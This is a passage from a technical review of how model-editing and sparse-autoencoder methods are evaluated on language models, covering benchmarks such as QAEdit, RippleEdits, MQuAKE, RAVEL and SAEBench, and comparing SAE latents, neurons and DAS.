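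That last problem affects any locality test with a fixed answer key. *Multilingual Knowledge Editing with Language-Agnostic Factual Neurons* (2024) defines locality as agreement with the unedited model, but many tests check agreement with the dataset instead. In *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) put 2,000 of zsRE's locality questions to an unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and only about 33% of its answers agreed with the dataset's. When scored token by token, with the correct earlier tokens supplied, the model got 40.6% on the questions it knew and 37.6% on those it didn't. With so little difference between the two, the score can't show whether an edit has destroyed the knowledge. The difference is small partly because a fluent model that has seen "Massachusetts" will probably continue with "Institute of Technology" whatever the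 question was.

Liu and colleagues propose leaving out the answer key and comparing the model with itself. Their baseline measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the next-token probabilities before and after the edit, p and p*:

D = Σ p(t) log [p(t) / p*(t)]

The sum is over all tokens t. D is zero if the edit changes nothing and grows as the two sets of probabilities move apart, so the drop from 0.90 to 0.50 for the Louvre would make D greater than zero.

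### Test conditions and QAEdit

An edit can score almost perfectly on reliability and still fail when someone asks the model an ordinary question. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) built QAEdit from 19,249 questions in three widely used question-answering datasets. A typical record contains the question "To whom was Grete Stern married?", its answer (Horacio Coppola), a rewording of the question, and an unrelated question about a London clock tower. They edited the right answers into models that had got the questions wrong. On Llama-2-7b-chat, six editing methods scored an average of 38.5%, whereas earlier work usually reported about 96%.

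Across three models, average reliability on QAEdit was 95.6% under the usual test conditions and 38.9% under realistic ones. Reliability also fell on the older datasets, from 95.6% to 43.8% on zsRE and from 96.5% to 55.7% on CounterFact, so the questions themselves were not the main cause of the drop.

The usual test conditions make it easier for an edited model to score well in several ways. One is teacher forcing, in which the tester gives the model the correct answer so far at every step. Suppose the correct answer is "Horacio Coppola" and each name is one token. A model that would have started with a different name is still given "Horacio", may well predict "Coppola" next, and then gets half credit for an answer it would not have produced on its own. The tester also cuts off the output at the length of the correct answer, which hides any errors after that point. When asked who won the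 first Nobel Prize in physics, one edited model gave Röntgen's full name and then kept repeating it. Another gave the edited answer "April 1st" and then contradicted it.

Yang and colleagues changed these conditions on 3,000 QAEdit questions with Llama-3-8b. Their results for three methods can be arranged so that each row adds one change to the row above it:

| Test condition | ROME | Fine-tuning | WISE |
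|---|---|---|---|
| Usual conditions | 98.5% | 100% | 90.8% |
| Add task instructions to the question | 93.0% | 93.7% | 83.8% |
| Let the model build on its own tokens | 85.1% | 80.0% | 59.2% |
| Have another model judge the answer | 78.3% | 75.1% | 48.2% |
| Let the model decide when to stop | 55.6% | 52.8% | 10.8% |

(WISE keeps its edits in an added memory and leaves the original weights unchanged.) Removing the cut-off lowered scores the most here, and the drop was even larger without task instructions, where ROME fell from 95.4% to 47.8%.

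Yang and colleagues also made 1,000 edits one after another, as someone keeping a model up to date might. Average reliability under realistic conditions fell to around 10%, and locality fell to about 21%. One method, GRACE, preserved every unrelated answer but got only about 2% of the edits right.

None of the six methods uses an SAE, so these figures do not measure how well edits to latents work. They show how much a reliability score depends on the test, and a gap between tests remains in later work. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (October 2026) reports at least 97.6% reliability on CounterFact for its own editor. On QAEdit's free-form questions, the same editor made 32.5% of previously wrong answers at least partly correct in one model and 44.6% in another.

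### Facts that should change too

If a model is edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it should also place the tower in Italy and, presumably, name the Tiber as the nearest river. CounterFact and zsRE don't test such consequences. *Editing Large Language Models* (2023) added a fourth measure, portability, for whether an edit carries over to other names for the subject, to the reversed relation and to questions that need a further step of reasoning.

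Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, went further. They define the ripple effect of an edit as all the other facts that the model must add, change or delete to match the new state of the world. Their benchmark, RippleEdits, checks facts within two steps of the edit against six criteria. Five of them apply directly to the Eiffel Tower:

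| Criterion | Example | Wanted after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | The country the Eiffel Tower is in | Italy |
| Compositionality I | The river through the Eiffel Tower's city | Tiber |
| Compositionality II | The city of the tower that houses the restaurant Le Jules Verne | Rome |
| Subject aliasing | The city of La Dame de Fer, a nickname for the tower | Rome |
| Relation specificity | The year the Eiffel Tower was completed | 1889, as before |

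The first compositionality test combines the edit with a fact about the new answer, Rome, while the second combines it with a fact that links another entity to the edited subject. The sixth criterion, preservation, applies to relations with several correct answers. For example, after an edit adds a new sibling for the musician Prince, the model should still list Tyka Nelson as his sister.

Cohen and colleagues drew their facts from Wikidata, a public database of triples. They used 2,000 facts that had recently been added or changed, 1,000 random ones and 1,000 about popular subjects. Edits come with an average of about 19 to 27 test questions each. The model writes up to 20 tokens, and any mention of the right answer counts as correct.

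Ripple scores leave out edits that failed outright and questions that the model could not answer beforehand. This avoids counting gaps in the model's knowledge as failures to update related facts, but it makes methods hard to compare. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), between 18 and 99 of 100 edits passed this filter, depending on the model and the method. A method that succeeds only on the 18 easiest edits could get a better ripple score than one that succeeds on 99.

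In *MQuAKE*, Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023) test longer chains. They link two to four facts so that the object of one is the subject of the next, then ask only about the end of the chain. In one example, they change the creator of the film character WALL-E to James Watt and the headquarters of the University of Glasgow to Beijing. The model must then name the city where the employer of WALL-E's creator has its headquarters. The correct answer changes from Emeryville, where Pixar is based, to Beijing. To reach it, the model needs both edits and the unedited fact that Watt worked at the University of Glasgow.

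The benchmark has 9,218 chains with invented changes and 1,868 with real changes from 2021 to 2023. Each chain comes with three wordings of the question, and a model gets credit if it answers any of them correctly. This scoring is generous, since a model that got each wording right a third of the time, independently, would score 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70%. But the unedited GPT-J answered only 40.5% of the questions correctly, even though Zhong and colleagues had kept only chains whose facts it could recall one by one. Some failures after an edit are therefore due to a weakness in multi-step reasoning that the model had before the edit.

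To separate these causes, *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) scores the edited fact, the unedited fact and the two-step question separately. If the model gets both facts right and the two-step question wrong, it has failed to combine the facts.

### RAVEL

RAVEL, from Huang and colleagues, is the main test of this kind for SAEs. It was not designed to grade finished edits. It tests whether an interpretability method can find the part of a hidden state that carries one attribute of a subject and nothing else. The subjects are of five types:

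| Type | Attributes | Subjects | Prompt templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | Country, language, latitude, longitude, time zone, continent | 3,552 | 150 |
| Nobel laureate | Award year, birth year, country of birth, field, gender | 928 | 100 |
| Verb | Definition, past tense, pronunciation, singular | 986 | 60 |
| Physical object | Biological category, colour, size, texture | 563 | 60 |
| Occupation | Duty, gender bias, industry, work location | 799 | 50 |

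Huang and colleagues split the data in two ways, both with half for training and a quarter each for development and testing. The Entity split holds back subjects, so a method trained on Paris and Tokyo might be tested on Lima. The Context split holds back prompt templates, so the method is tested on familiar cities with new wording. A method that had only memorised which latents matter for Paris could do well on the Context split and badly on the Entity split.

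The test itself is the interchange intervention with Paris and Tokyo described earlier, applied at the last token of the subject's name. Let x be a prompt about subject E (Paris) and x′ one about subject E′ (Tokyo). Write II(F, x, x′) for the token that the model predicts on x when the part F of its hidden state takes the value it had on x′. For an attribute A, such as the country,

Cause(A) = share of cases where II(F, x, x′) is the value of A for E′

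Isolation(A) = average over every other attribute A* of the share of cases where II(F, x*, x′) is still the value of A* for E

Disentangle(A) = ½ [Cause(A) + Isolation(A)]

Here x* is a prompt that asks about A* instead of A. If an intervention changes the country as intended in 68 of 100 cases and leaves the other attributes unchanged in 74 of 100, it scores (0.68 + 0.74) / 2 = 0.71.

Making no edit gives an average score of about 0.5. The test uses prompts that the model answers correctly, so with no intervention Isolation is 1 and Cause is about 0. (Cause can be a little higher if the two subjects share a value, as Paris and Berlin share a continent.) A perfect swap of everything about Paris for everything about Tokyo also averages about 0.5, with a Cause of 1 and an Isolation of about 0. A method therefore has to score above 0.5 to show any ability to separate attributes. In practice,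 swapping the whole hidden state in Llama2-7B scored about 0.40, and the SAE in the same experiments scored just under 0.5.

The average can also hide how an intervention failed. An intervention with a Cause of 1.00 and an Isolation of 0.42 scores 0.71 too, although it disturbs the other attributes more often than not. CounterFact's combined score penalises a low score on any one measure more heavily, because it is the harmonic mean of reliability, generalisation and locality, which is close to zero if any of the three is. With the harmonic mean, the two interventions that tie at 0.71 would score 0.71 and 0.59, and doing nothing would score about zero.

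Isolation is an average over the attributes that should stay the same, so it depends on how many there are. Suppose that changing a city's country always changes its language too, but never any of the other four attributes. Isolation is then 4/5, and with a perfect Cause the final score is 0.90. SAEBench, from Karvonen and colleagues, uses only cities and Nobel laureates, with three attributes each, which for cities are country, continent and language. The same intervention would have an Isolation of 1/2 there and score 0.75.

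Scores from RAVEL and SAEBench are also hard to compare because the two benchmarks choose latents differently. Huang and colleagues choose latents with a linear classifier that predicts the attribute, while SAEBench trains its mask directly on Cause and Isolation. Like RAVEL, SAEBench drops the reconstruction error in this evaluation, because adding it back often lowered the Disentangle score by about 0.02.

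CounterFact's locality score measures whether an edit changes the same attribute of other subjects, for instance whether the model still places the Louvre in Paris, while RAVEL's isolation score measures whether it changes other attributes of the same subject. If an experimenter alters latents only when a prompt mentions the Eiffel Tower, the answer to a question about the Louvre can't change, even if the edit corrupts what the model says about the tower's height or age. RAVEL would be the better test of that edit, but it scores only a single predicted token, so it can't detect the repetition and self-contradiction that QAEdit revealed.

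### When one test's success is another's error

The same answer can count in an edit's favor on RippleEdits and against it on RAVEL. Karvonen and colleagues describe success on RAVEL as making a model place Paris in Japan while it still says that people there speak French. For RippleEdits, Cohen and colleagues write that if an edit moves Rome from Italy to France, the language spoken in Rome should change as well. If the model in the Paris example says that people there speak Japanese, the edit meets Cohen and colleagues' standard but gets a lower Isolation score on RAVEL.

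To get a perfect score on RAVEL, a model edited to put Paris in Japan must still put it in Europe and leave its language unchanged. Whether the language should change is debatable, since a city can change country and keep its language. But the continent should change, because a city in Japan is in Asia, and Huang and colleagues themselves point out that the country entails the continent.

The two standards agree for most pairs of attributes. Under both, changing a Nobel laureate's field should not change the laureate's gender, and relation specificity in RippleEdits is much the same test as Isolation. The standards conflict only when one attribute depends on another. For each relation, RippleEdits has a hand-written list of the other relations that depend on it. Adding or removing a relation from that list can change whether the same model behavior counts as damage or as a required ripple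 effect.

The right standard depends on the purpose of the edit. If the purpose is to test whether a latent stands for the country alone, editing the country should leave the language unchanged, because otherwise the latent might stand for both. An edit meant to update the model's knowledge should also change whatever follows from the new country, including the language. A low Isolation score isn't necessarily evidence against the latents. If later layers computed the language from the country, even a clean change to the country would alter the language, and the score would fall although the model's inference was correct.

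Huang and colleagues publish a table for cities that shows, for every pair of attributes, how often an edit aimed at one also changes the other. Readers can use it to decide whether, for example, a change in a city's language after an edit to its country is an error or a consequence of the new country. A single average doesn't allow this because it combines all the pairs.

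## Can one attribute be changed while the others stay the same?

To change a model's answer for Paris's country to Japan while keeping its answer for the language as French, an experimenter has to find latents that encode the country but not the language. RAVEL and SAEBench score such edits by averaging Cause (how often the intended attribute changes) and Isolation (how often the others stay the same). All scores below are out of 100.

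### Choosing which latents to copy

In SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues take the hidden states at "Paris" and "Tokyo" and encode both with the SAE. This gives two lists of activations, z_P and z_T, which they combine using a mask m:

z′ = (1 − m) × z_P + m × z_T

The mask m has one number per latent and is multiplied entry by entry. A latent takes its activation from Tokyo where m is 1 and keeps its activation from Paris where m is 0. They decode z′, replace the hidden state at "Paris" with the result, and read the model's answers about the country and the language.

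Nobody picks the latents by looking at what they respond to. A training procedure finds the mask by trying edits and adjusting it until the model gives the wanted answers. Each entry of the mask has the form

m = 1 / (1 + e^(−a/T))

where training adjusts a for each latent and gradually lowers the temperature T. With a = 2 and T = 10, m is 0.55, so the edit mixes the two cities' activations. When T has fallen to 0.1, m is practically 1 and the edit copies Tokyo's activation in full. Karvonen and colleagues train on 7,000 examples, half of which call for a changed answer and half for an unchanged one, and test on 3,000 others.

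The SAE learns its latents without labels, but the mask depends on thousands of labelled answers. A high score shows that some set of latents encodes a city's country without its language, but a person might not have been able to find that set by looking at which latents activate on "Paris".

The main rival to SAEs in these tests, distributed alignment search (DAS), uses the same kind of supervision but is not restricted to a fixed set of latents or neurons. (In this section, a neuron is one coordinate of the hidden state.) DAS learns k new directions at right angles to each other and copies only the part of the hidden state that lies along them:

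h′ = h_P + QQᵀ(h_T − h_P)

Here h_P and h_T are the hidden states for Paris and Tokyo, and the columns of Q are the learned directions.

Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, and later layers compute the country from their sum and the language from their difference. Paris is (3, 1), with sum 4 and difference 2. Tokyo is (4, 6), with sum 10 and difference −2. Copying Tokyo's first number into Paris's state gives (4, 1), and copying its second gives (3, 6). Both copies change the sum and the difference. DAS can learn the direction (1, 1) and copy only the sum, which gives (6, 4), with Tokyo's sum and Paris's difference. An SAE with one latent for the sum and another for the difference could do the same.

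### The first RAVEL results

Huang and colleagues ran the first comparison in 2024 on Llama2-7B, with all five types of subject:

| Part of the hidden state copied | New subjects | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| SAE latents | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Neurons, with a trained mask | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| DAS directions | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Multi-task DAS directions | 60.1 | 65.6 |

Ordinary DAS training rewards only the intended change. The multi-task version also rewards leaving the other attributes alone.

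The SAE did worse than the neurons, but the comparison was uneven. Training for the neurons and DAS used the results of interventions, while the linear classifier that chose the SAE's latents was trained without them. A latent can predict a city's country well without having much effect on the model's answer.

The results for cities, here on new subjects, show how the SAE's edits failed:

| Attribute to change | SAE: Cause | SAE: Isolation | Multi-task DAS: Cause | Multi-task DAS: Isolation |
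|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 70.0 | 40.4 | 65.6 | 82.7 |
| Language | 5.0 | 91.8 | 51.7 | 86.4 |
| Continent | 15.2 | 82.5 | 69.2 | 92.1 |
| Time zone | 13.6 | 91.1 | 62.4 | 92.9 |
| Latitude | 17.4 | 92.1 | 47.6 | 91.4 |
| Longitude | 21.2 | 93.3 | 46.0 | 93.1 |

Copying the latents for the country usually changed the country, but it changed most of the other attributes too. Copying the latents for any of the other five attributes had little effect. This is partly because Huang and colleagues report the setting with the highest average score for each attribute. An edit that does nothing already scores about 50, so an almost empty set of latents can score best.

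Multi-task DAS improved on ordinary DAS by changing the other attributes less. Across the six city attributes, Isolation rose from 51.3 to 89.8, while Cause fell from 73.0 to 57.1.

### Four SAEs on GPT-2 small

Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, made the comparison fairer by training a mask for the SAE latents as well as for the neurons. They tested only two attributes of cities, country and continent. GPT-2 small gets few such facts right, so they put five worked examples in each prompt and kept the 40 cities with single-token names whose country and continent the model predicted correctly. They paired every city with every city, which gave 1,600 interventions on the country and 1,600 on the continent, and held back 20% of the 3,200 for testing.

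They tested four public SAEs. One was OpenAI's TopK SAE and another was a standard ReLU SAE by Joseph Bloom. The other two came from Apollo Research, which had trained them "end to end", meaning that the loss also penalises changes in the model's final output. The second Apollo SAE was trained to match the hidden states of later layers too. These are the results for changing the country at layer 1:

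| Units | Country changed | Continent kept | Score | Countries still correct after reconstruction alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 96 | 46 | 71 | 100 |
| OpenAI SAE | 95 | 51 | 73 | 95 |
| Apollo SAE, with later layers | 86 | 33 | 59 | 1 |
| Apollo SAE | 84 | 24 | 54 | 67 |
| Bloom SAE | 49 | 36 | 43 | 56 |
| DAS | 94 | 93 | 94 | 100 |

A score of 71 or 73 may not show any separation between attributes. The neuron mask copied 89% of the coordinates, so the edit replaced nearly everything about Paris with Tokyo, which explains why the country changed in 96% of cases. The continent stayed the same in 46% of cases, but if both cities are in Europe, it stays the same even when the edit copies the whole hidden state.

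If 25 of the 40 cities were on one continent, 10 on a second and 5 on a third, 47% of the pairs would share a continent, and copying everything would score about 73. The edits to the continent fit the same pattern in reverse. There the neuron mask copied only 12% of the coordinates, the country stayed the same in 97% of cases, and the continent came out as intended in 48%. Copying nothing might well give similar numbers.

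A method can copy a large share of the hidden state and still usually leave the other attribute unchanged. DAS copied 76% of its directions to change the country and kept the continent in 93% of cases. The OpenAI SAE behaved much more like the neurons. Only about 2% of its latents were active, and the mask copied roughly 70% of those. Its two-point lead over the neurons at layer 1 is therefore weak evidence that its latents separate the two attributes better. At layer 5, it scored 70 to the neurons' 73.

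DAS's score of 94 shows that it separates the attributes, because neither copying everything nor copying nothing could produce that score. But the same 40 cities appear in training and testing, only in different pairs. GPT-2 small's hidden state has 768 dimensions, so DAS could find directions that work only for those 40 cities. Chaudhary and Geiger chose this easy test to give the SAEs the best chance, but it doesn't measure how well DAS would do on a new city.

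### Knowledge lost before any edit

For the last column of the table, Chaudhary and Geiger replaced the hidden state with the SAE's unedited reconstruction. At layer 1, the OpenAI SAE kept 95% of countries and continents. The Bloom SAE kept 56% of countries and 47% of continents, so its low score is partly due to poor reconstruction and not just to latents that mix the two attributes. At layer 5, the four SAEs kept between 77% and 88% of countries.

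At layer 1, the Apollo SAE that also matches later layers kept 1% of the countries and none of the continents, yet edits with it produced the intended country in 86% of cases. These results are hard to reconcile, because if the reconstruction had erased what the model knew about each city, copying latents from another city should not have brought back a correct country. Chaudhary and Geiger don't explain this, so that SAE's layer 1 figures warrant caution.

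The size of the reconstruction error does not reliably indicate how much knowledge survives. At layer 5, the Apollo SAEs had more than twice the squared error of the Bloom SAE but kept more of the countries, perhaps because their training took the model's output into account. At layer 11, the last layer, the Bloom SAE's error was more than a thousand times larger than at layer 1, but the model still got every answer right. No later layer reads the city's position, so changes there cannot affect the answer.

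### Newer models and newer SAEs

GPT-2 small is a weak model, and the SAEs for it are early ones. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, repeated the comparison on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They trained masks over neurons and over the latents of two public collections of SAEs, Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, and concluded that SAE latents were no better than neurons. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, give the results for cities. These are the scores for Gemma-2-2B at whichever layer worked best:

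| Part of the hidden state copied | Continent | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 62 | 57 | 56 |
| Neurons, with a trained mask | 71 | 65 | 58 |
| SAE latents, with a trained mask | 72 | 56 | 59 |
| DAS directions | 85 | 67 | 70 |

For the continent and the language, the latents and the neurons scored within a point of each other. For the country, the latents did slightly worse than copying the whole hidden state. On Llama-3.1-8B, the latents scored 2 to 8 points lower than the neurons on all three attributes.

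Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs of seven designs on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M. Matryoshka SAEs did best on RAVEL at the usual sparsity of 20 to 200 active latents per token, and standard ReLU SAEs did worst. Scores tended to be higher when more than 400 latents were active per token. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that an SAE with few active latents has to pack several concepts into each one. If so, keeping the list of active latents short enough to read may make the latents worse for editing.

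Recent SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B score around 70 on this test. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports 71.7 for one configuration, averaged over five training runs, with a Cause of 69.8 and an Isolation of 73.6. The researchers trained these SAEs on whitened hidden states, which are rescaled to vary equally in every direction. Cause and Isolation are nearly equal here, unlike in the neuron results on GPT-2 small. An edit that copied everything or nothing would score high on one and low on the other, so these latents probably separate the attributes to some degree. Still, the edit fails to make the intended change in about three cases out of ten and disturbs another attribute in about a quarter.

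A supervised method that combines multi-task DAS with a trained mask scored 87 in SAEBench. It got ten passes through the training data, while the SAE masks got only two. Karvonen and colleagues say it needed more because it has more parameters to train. The gap in scores suggests that Gemma-2-2B keeps these attributes more separate than the SAEs' latents do.

It isn't clear which defect of the SAEs accounts for the gap. Feature splitting and absorption are obvious candidates. Matryoshka SAEs reduce both and do well on RAVEL, but the C²R penalty from Jin and colleagues reduces both without raising the RAVEL score.

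### Why the scores do not line up

The best SAE on GPT-2 small scored 73 in 2024, and an SAE on Gemma-2-2B scored 72 in 2026. That doesn't mean SAEs have made no progress, because the two tests had little in common:

| Study | Model | Attributes | How the study chose latents | Test cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Llama2-7B | 23, for five types of subject | Linear classifier | New subjects or new prompts |
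| Chaudhary and Geiger | GPT-2 small | 2, for cities | Trained mask | New pairs of the same 40 cities |
| Karvonen and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B, Pythia-160M | 6, for cities and Nobel laureates | Trained mask | 3,000 separate examples |
| Mueller and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B | 3, for cities | Trained mask | Separate test set |

Isolation depends on the number of attributes and the choice of subjects. If many pairs of cities share a continent, an edit gets credit for continents that it never had to change or protect. Every study tests only facts that the model already gets right, so a stronger model is tested on a longer and more varied list of cities.

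Mueller and colleagues also use a different score, the share of interventions after which the model gives the expected answer, instead of averaging Cause and Isolation. Some of their scores are for a fixed layer and others are for the best of many layers, which makes the results look better.

Tests can differ even when they use the same benchmark and the same model name. For example, *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili, 2025) ran SAEBench on a copy of Gemma-2-2B with half of the weights in its attention and MLP layers set to zero.

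Comparisons within one study avoid most of these problems. In the three studies that compared neurons, SAE latents and DAS, DAS scored higher than both, and the latents never scored more than a couple of points above the neurons.

### Pairs that no method could separate

Even with full supervision, all five methods that Huang and colleagues tried on Llama2-7B had trouble separating a city's country from its language and its latitude from its longitude. When they trained DAS to change one attribute of such a pair, the other tended to change too, and the multi-task version could not prevent this. Language and continent, however, could be separated.

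The five methods have different training objectives but fail on the same pairs, so the cause may lie in the model. If Llama2-7B stores only the country at "Paris" and computes the language later, no edit there can change the language without changing the country. The language results are consistent with this: on new prompts, ordinary DAS changed the language in 54% of cases, while multi-task DAS, which must keep the country unchanged, changed it in only 20%.

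On new cities, multi-task DAS did better, changing the language in 51.7% of cases with an Isolation of 86.4. Isolation is an average over five other attributes, so changing the country every time the language changed would have lowered it by only about 10 points. The method could therefore have scored 86.4 without separating language from country at all.

Latitude and longitude need a different explanation, because neither follows from the other. Huang and colleagues note that the two are only weakly correlated but have the same kind of answer, a number. The model might store a city's position as a single unit. It's also possible that no direction stands for latitude in general. At layer 7, a linear probe gave the right latitude for only 18% of cities that it had not seen in training and the right longitude for 13%, compared with 78% for the country. (The edits to cities were at layer 16,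 where this might be different.)

Two attributes can sometimes be separated even when one determines the other. A city's country determines its continent, yet DAS separated the two in GPT-2 small, at least for those 40 cities. A model can apparently represent the two separately, even though it could derive the continent from the country.

All five methods may also miss the same things, because they look only for coordinates or straight directions in a single hidden state, at the last token of the city's name. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that an attribute may be spread over several tokens or layers. When they used multi-task DAS to change the country, Isolation rose from about 50 at layer 8 to about 80 at layer 16, so two attributes that seem inseparable at one layer may be separable at a later one.

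Arad and colleagues report that a more flexible variant of DAS, which adds a nonlinear function, separated the attributes better. At the best layer of Llama-3.1-8B, it raised the score for the country from 64 to 79 and the score for the language from 70 to 79. So at least some of the apparent entanglement in the model could have been a limit of ordinary DAS.

But Arad and colleagues warn that a sufficiently expressive method can find almost any variable, including one the model doesn't use, and they call for more controls to rule this out. A mask trained over tens of thousands of latents is also very flexible, so it matters whether randomised SAEs would score just as well.

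## Do good scores show that the latents are the model's own units?

A trained mask might change a model's answer about Paris as intended even if no latent matched any of the model's own features. If a latent does match the model's own "in France" feature, changing it changes the information that later layers use, so the edit should also work on untested prompts. There is less reason to expect this if the chosen latents only happen to push the tested answers the right way.

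No one has a list of a real model's features, so researchers rely on indirect evidence, such as how well an SAE rebuilds hidden states and whether edits to its latents work. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this evidence by training SAEs on artificial hidden states whose features they knew, and by running the usual benchmarks on SAEs with random parts.

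### Artificial hidden states with known features

Korznikov and colleagues drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each artificial hidden state by adding up about 20 of them with varying strengths. They then trained four designs of SAE on these states: TopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka and BatchTopK, which is a version of TopK that picks the largest activations across a whole batch of hidden states. Every SAE had 3,200 latents with about 20 active at a time, matching the data.

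When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them and the other three designs recovered almost none. In the BatchTopK SAE, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity above 0.8. Yet the three SAEs that failed still explained about 67% of the variance in the hidden states. (An SAE that always predicted the average would explain 0%, and a perfect one 100%.)

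In a more realistic version, some features were much rarer than others. All four designs explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the others recovered 7% to 9%. They found the most frequent features and missed nearly all the rest.

An SAE loses very little by missing the rare features. Feature frequencies ranged from about 1 in 16 hidden states to about 1 in 316,000, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all activations and the rarest half account for less than 1%.

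This could make rare facts hard to edit. An SAE's training text probably mentions Paris far more often than the Republic of Ingushetia. If real features behave like the artificial ones, an SAE will have latents for countries and languages but may have none for a particular obscure fact. An experimenter would then have to edit latents for more common things, which would affect other facts too. But a rare fact may not need its own latent. Deng and colleagues steered Gemma-2-2B by combining country latents with relation latents, and the model might represent Ingushetia through common attributes such as being in Russia.

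It's hard to say how closely these results carry over to real models. Korznikov and colleagues argue that real features would be harder to recover, because their artificial features occur independently of each other. But the artificial task is harder in another way, because its features interfere with each other more. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.1, compared with about 0.02 in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B. On SynthSAEBench, a synthetic benchmark with correlated features, the average cosine between the true and learned features with 100 active latents was 0.83 for TopK and between 0.38 and 0.50 for the other three designs.

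### SAEs with random parts

For real hidden states, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with three kinds that are partly random:

- A frozen decoder SAE gives every latent a random decoder direction that training can't change. Training still determines when each latent fires.
- A frozen encoder SAE uses random weights to determine which inputs activate each latent. Training sets only the activation threshold and the decoder.
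- A softly frozen decoder SAE lets each decoder direction move, as long as its cosine with its random starting direction stays at 0.8 or above.

Korznikov and colleagues trained these SAEs on 500 million tokens and scored them on RAVEL, using a scale from 0 to 1. At layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, ordinary BatchTopK SAEs with 160 or more active latents per token scored 0.72 to 0.74. The frozen decoders scored 0.57 to 0.62 and the frozen encoder 0.63, while the softly frozen decoder scored 0.78. They conclude that success at causal editing isn't enough to distinguish learned latents from random directions.

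They also repeated the test at a later layer and in a second model. These are averages over three seeds for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active latents:

| SAE | Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | Gemma-2-2B, layer 19 | Llama-3-8B, layer 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.720 | 0.512 | 0.533 |
| Softly frozen decoder | 0.728 | 0.509 | 0.519 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.641 | 0.492 | 0.492 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.562 | 0.492 | 0.486 |

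Only the layer 12 results are informative. An edit that does nothing scores about 0.5, and so does every SAE in the other two columns, whether trained or frozen. The trained SAEs barely edited anything there, so those columns don't show that frozen SAEs edit as well as trained ones.

At layer 12, training clearly helps. The ordinary SAE scores 0.22 above 0.5, the frozen encoder 0.14 above and the frozen decoder 0.06 above. In Korznikov and colleagues' significance tests at this layer, the ordinary SAEs beat every fully frozen version. Their claim that random baselines match trained SAEs at editing therefore depends on the softly frozen decoder.

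### How much a softly frozen SAE can learn

Let r be a latent's random starting direction. Any direction d of length one that has a cosine of 0.8 with r can be written as

d = 0.8 r + 0.6 u

where u has length one and lies at right angles to r. (The lengths work out because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1.) Training can choose u freely. In 2,304 dimensions, almost any feature f is nearly at right angles to r, so training can set u to f. The latent then has a cosine of 0.6 with the feature, about 30 times the typical overlap between two random directions. With a fully frozen decoder, even the best placed of 73,728 random directions would probably reach a cosine of only about 0.1.

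The leftover part, 0.8 r, pushes the hidden state in an irrelevant direction, but combining several latents can make it smaller relative to the part along f. Suppose four latents with unrelated starting directions all learn f and fire with strength 1. Together they add 4 × 0.6 = 2.4 along f. Their random parts partly cancel, so they add only about 0.8 × √4 = 1.6 in other directions. A trained mask can copy all four latents at once.

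Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature has a less than 1 in 10³⁰⁰ chance of being within reach of any softly frozen direction. This rules out latents that coincide with the feature, but training could still produce latents that capture much of it, so the softly frozen SAE is a poor substitute for a random one.

Its score still gives a reason to doubt that a high RAVEL score proves each latent is a feature. At the limit, every direction is still mostly its random start, and this did not lower the score. Tighter limits made only a modest difference. With a minimum cosine of 0.9, the free part has a length of 0.44 and the SAE scored 0.71. With a minimum of 0.95, the free part has a length of 0.31 and the SAE scored 0.68.

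Ordinary SAEs may also retain some of their random initialization. Korznikov and colleagues followed an ordinary JumpReLU SAE through training. After 10% of the steps, it already explained 82% of the variance, close to its final 86%. At that point, most of its decoder directions still had a cosine similarity of around 0.8 with their initial values.

### What a mask can find by chance

With a large enough dictionary, some latents will suit almost any purpose by chance. For example, if 73,728 latents each fired on a random half of all cities, and we tested them on 20 cities, ten of them in Asia, about 95 would correctly separate Asian cities from the others in at least 17 of the 20 cases. A mask that copied those latents might look good on the 20 cities, but it would fail on new ones.

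Real frozen SAEs have an advantage over this coin-flipping. The hidden states for Kyoto and Osaka presumably resemble each other, so a random encoder will often respond to both similarly. A latent that fires for some Japanese cities by luck would then tend to fire for others, including those absent from the mask's training data. Each frozen SAE also has one trained half, and the mask is trained on top of that.

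The frozen encoder's 0.64 is therefore a better baseline than 0.5 for judging an SAE at layer 12. The ordinary SAE, with its learned encoder, scores 0.72, which improves on that baseline by about 0.08. This gain is real but much smaller than the 0.22 gain over 0.5.

Interpretability scores have the same problem. Korznikov and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini describe latents and predict from the descriptions which texts would activate them. It was right 90% of the time for an ordinary BatchTopK SAE and 88% for a softly frozen one. Even with a frozen encoder, roughly 30% of latents scored above 70%, compared with 50% for guessing. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn that SAEs and other methods can give plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

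### How far to trust a RAVEL score

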